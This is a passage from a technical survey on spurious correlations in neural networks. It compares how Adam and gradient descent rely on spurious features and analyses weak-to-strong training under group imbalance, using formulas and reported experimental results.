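The same bias appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a square whose colour encoded the core feature and a circle whose colour encoded the spurious one. When the circle was large enough, an image network relied more on the circle's colour than on the square's, even if the circle's colour predicted the label less well. On Waterbirds, removing parts of the background or its colour improved accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds. These results, like the gain from whitening on Waterbirds, support the scale explanation and extend it to networks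 without separate noise inputs.

### Gradient descent and Adam

Many networks, including most language models, are trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Without averaging over steps, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient.

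Vasudeva and colleagues compare the two on Gaussian data with two input features. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. The best boundary bends around the single cluster, so it uses both features.

They prove that under gradient descent all hidden units of a two-layer ReLU network end up aligned with the horizontal axis, so the boundary is a straight vertical line. With sign-based steps, the vertical weights of many units keep growing, however small their gradients are. The boundary then bends, and for a very wide network it is

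3x₁ + |x₂| = 0

The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that falls linearly with the margin. In experiments with a limited sample, the logistic loss and ordinary Adam, the boundaries had the same shapes, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher. Both features are also reliable in this task, so it shows a preference for simple boundaries but doesn't test reliance on a spurious feature.

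Their other experiments do test it. In the next table, "coloured patch" is a digit task in which the colour of a patch matches the correct label during training and the wrong label at test time. "Boolean features" uses Qiu and colleagues' staircases with κ = 0.95.

 (This reads the paper's stated "correlation strength" of 0.9 as ρ. Under Qiu and colleagues' own definition, it would be κ.)

| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
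|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch, test accuracy | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Digit above vehicle, worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit above vehicle, after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Boolean features, test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Boolean features, correlation with the core feature after retraining | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, with each method tuned separately. A gap remains after retraining the last layer, which shows that the two methods learned different hidden features. A theory of the last layer alone can't explain that difference.

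The choice of optimizer also affects how much a linear classifier relies on the spurious feature. Vasudeva and colleagues note that on separable data, Adam converges to the classifier whose largest single weight is as small as possible, whereas gradient descent converges to the shortest weight vector. For a single cow on grass with x_core = 1 and x_spu = 5, Adam converges to the weights (1/6, 1/6), so the background supplies 83% of the output, compared with 96% under gradient descent.

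With many noise coordinates, however, the linear theory predicts that Adam does worse than gradient descent. When N is large, Adam can memorise by spreading tiny weights over all N noise coordinates. Both real weights then end up at the same small limit, and R approaches γ even if the core feature is exact. For γ = 5, R therefore approaches 5, compared with 0.85 for gradient descent at λ = 0.4. Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments don't test this prediction.

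The results on memorisation, geometric skew and scale depend on gradient descent's tendency to find short weight vectors, so their formulas don't apply to Adam. The information explanation still applies, because when the data aren't separable, the logistic loss has a single minimum, and any method that reaches it gives the same classifier.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model (the student) trains on data labeled by a weaker model (the teacher). *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines when the student still outperforms its teacher if the groups are unbalanced.

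They analyse linear regression on fixed, pretrained features. The target depends only on a vector of core features, plus noise. A group feature describes whether the background is typical for the animal. The teacher and student both receive the core features and the products of these with parts of the group feature, but the teacher generally receives more of these products. The correct weights on the products are zero, so both models could learn the right rule, and their errors come from noisy labels and limited data.

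Let q_ℓ, q_u and q_t be the minority shares in the teacher's labelled data, the student's unlabelled data and the test data. Let M be the squared distance between the groups divided by the noise variance of the group feature. If the two models use unrelated parts of the group feature and unlabelled data are plentiful, the errors are proportional to

teacher: p + (q_t − q_ℓ)² · M

student: 1 + (q_u − q_ℓ)² · M

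where p, which is at least 2, is one more than the number of parts of the group feature that the teacher uses. The student therefore always does better when q_u = q_ℓ. The student can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes on the products, so it learns only their average over the unlabelled data. That average is smallest when the unlabelled data have the same mix as the data on which the teacher trained.

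When the shares differ, the student can do worse than the teacher. With q_ℓ = 0.4, q_u = 0.1 and a balanced test set, the formulas predict this if M exceeds 12.5 · (p − 1). But these formulas count only the variance within each group. The paper's definition of the data also implies variance between groups. If we include it, the student outperforms the teacher in this example for every M. The student's error is still lowest when the shares match.

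Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets by training only the last layers of five pretrained networks. When the teacher had trained on unbalanced data, students outperformed it on average if the unlabelled data had the same imbalance. As the unlabelled data became more balanced, their advantage shrank in both average and worst-group accuracy. The test set and the teacher's training data stayed the same, so the students were getting worse. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, having more minority examples in the unlabelled data helped the students.

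The prediction that adding minority examples reduces reliance on the spurious feature assumes correct labels. A biased teacher mislabels many minority examples, which changes the prediction. The experiments do not show what happens when training also changes the student's hidden features.

Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples about which it is most confident, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less heavily. This remedy needs no group labels and raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher is biased and the unlabelled data are balanced, the selection tends to remove minority examples, which brings the student's data closer to the mix of groups in the teacher's data.
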